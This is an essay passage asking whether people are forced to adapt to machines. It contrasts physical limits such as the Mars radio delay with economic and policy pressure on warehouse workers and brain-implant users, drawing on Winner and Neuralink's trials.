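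Users adapt somewhat even to well-designed machines. The man in Card and colleagues' study found moving his face silently less tiring than making sounds. He switched, and his speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. In tests, 96.5 per cent of words were correct when he spoke silently, compared with more than 99 per cent when he made sounds. The researchers had encouraged him to use whatever felt natural, so he could decide whether the extra speed was worth the extra errors. A warehouse worker who changes how she moves to suit a machine may have no such choice, because her employer sets the pace and can dismiss her.

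Licklider and Norman show that machines can be made to fit people, but that doesn't guarantee that those with the power to choose will want this. A patient who tests an implant can influence its design because Neuralink needs his opinion. A warehouse owner may listen to the packers if they can strike, if injuries cost money or if the law requires it. The packers have less influence if they are easy to replace.

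### What "forced" means

Physics sometimes forces people to stop steering machines. No law or invention will shorten the radio delay to Mars, so a robot there has to balance itself. But such limits don't require anyone to pack boxes faster, want different things or have brain surgery.

Economic pressure is different because people can refuse to adapt, though they may lose money. A worker can leave a job with a punishing pace but may then be unable to pay the rent. An owner who slows the robots may lose customers to a rival who doesn't. Policy can also force people to adapt, as when a government requires everyone to use an app for a public service. It can also protect people from having to adapt, as California's law shows.

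One way to tell these apart is to ask what would happen if everyone involved agreed to stop. The radio delay would remain. The pressure on the warehouse owner would disappear if every rival slowed down, and a government could repeal its rule. The pressure to adapt that people attribute to technology often comes from other people, who could in principle agree to act differently.

That agreement may be very hard to reach. In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, Winner asked whether the requirements of an advanced technological society might govern it no matter who holds office. Replacing the warehouse manager might change little, because the new one would face the same rivals and delivery times. Yet Winner didn't conclude that people had to submit, and in *The Whale and the Reactor* he asked how they could limit technology to suit "the kind of world we would like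 to build".

For now, hardly anyone is under pressure to have a brain implant. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, and no regulator had approved its device by late October. The participants have severe disabilities and good reasons of their own to volunteer. If implants became safe and useful for healthy people and employers began to prefer workers who had them, other workers could come under economic pressure to get one. A law against asking job applicants about implants might relieve that pressure.
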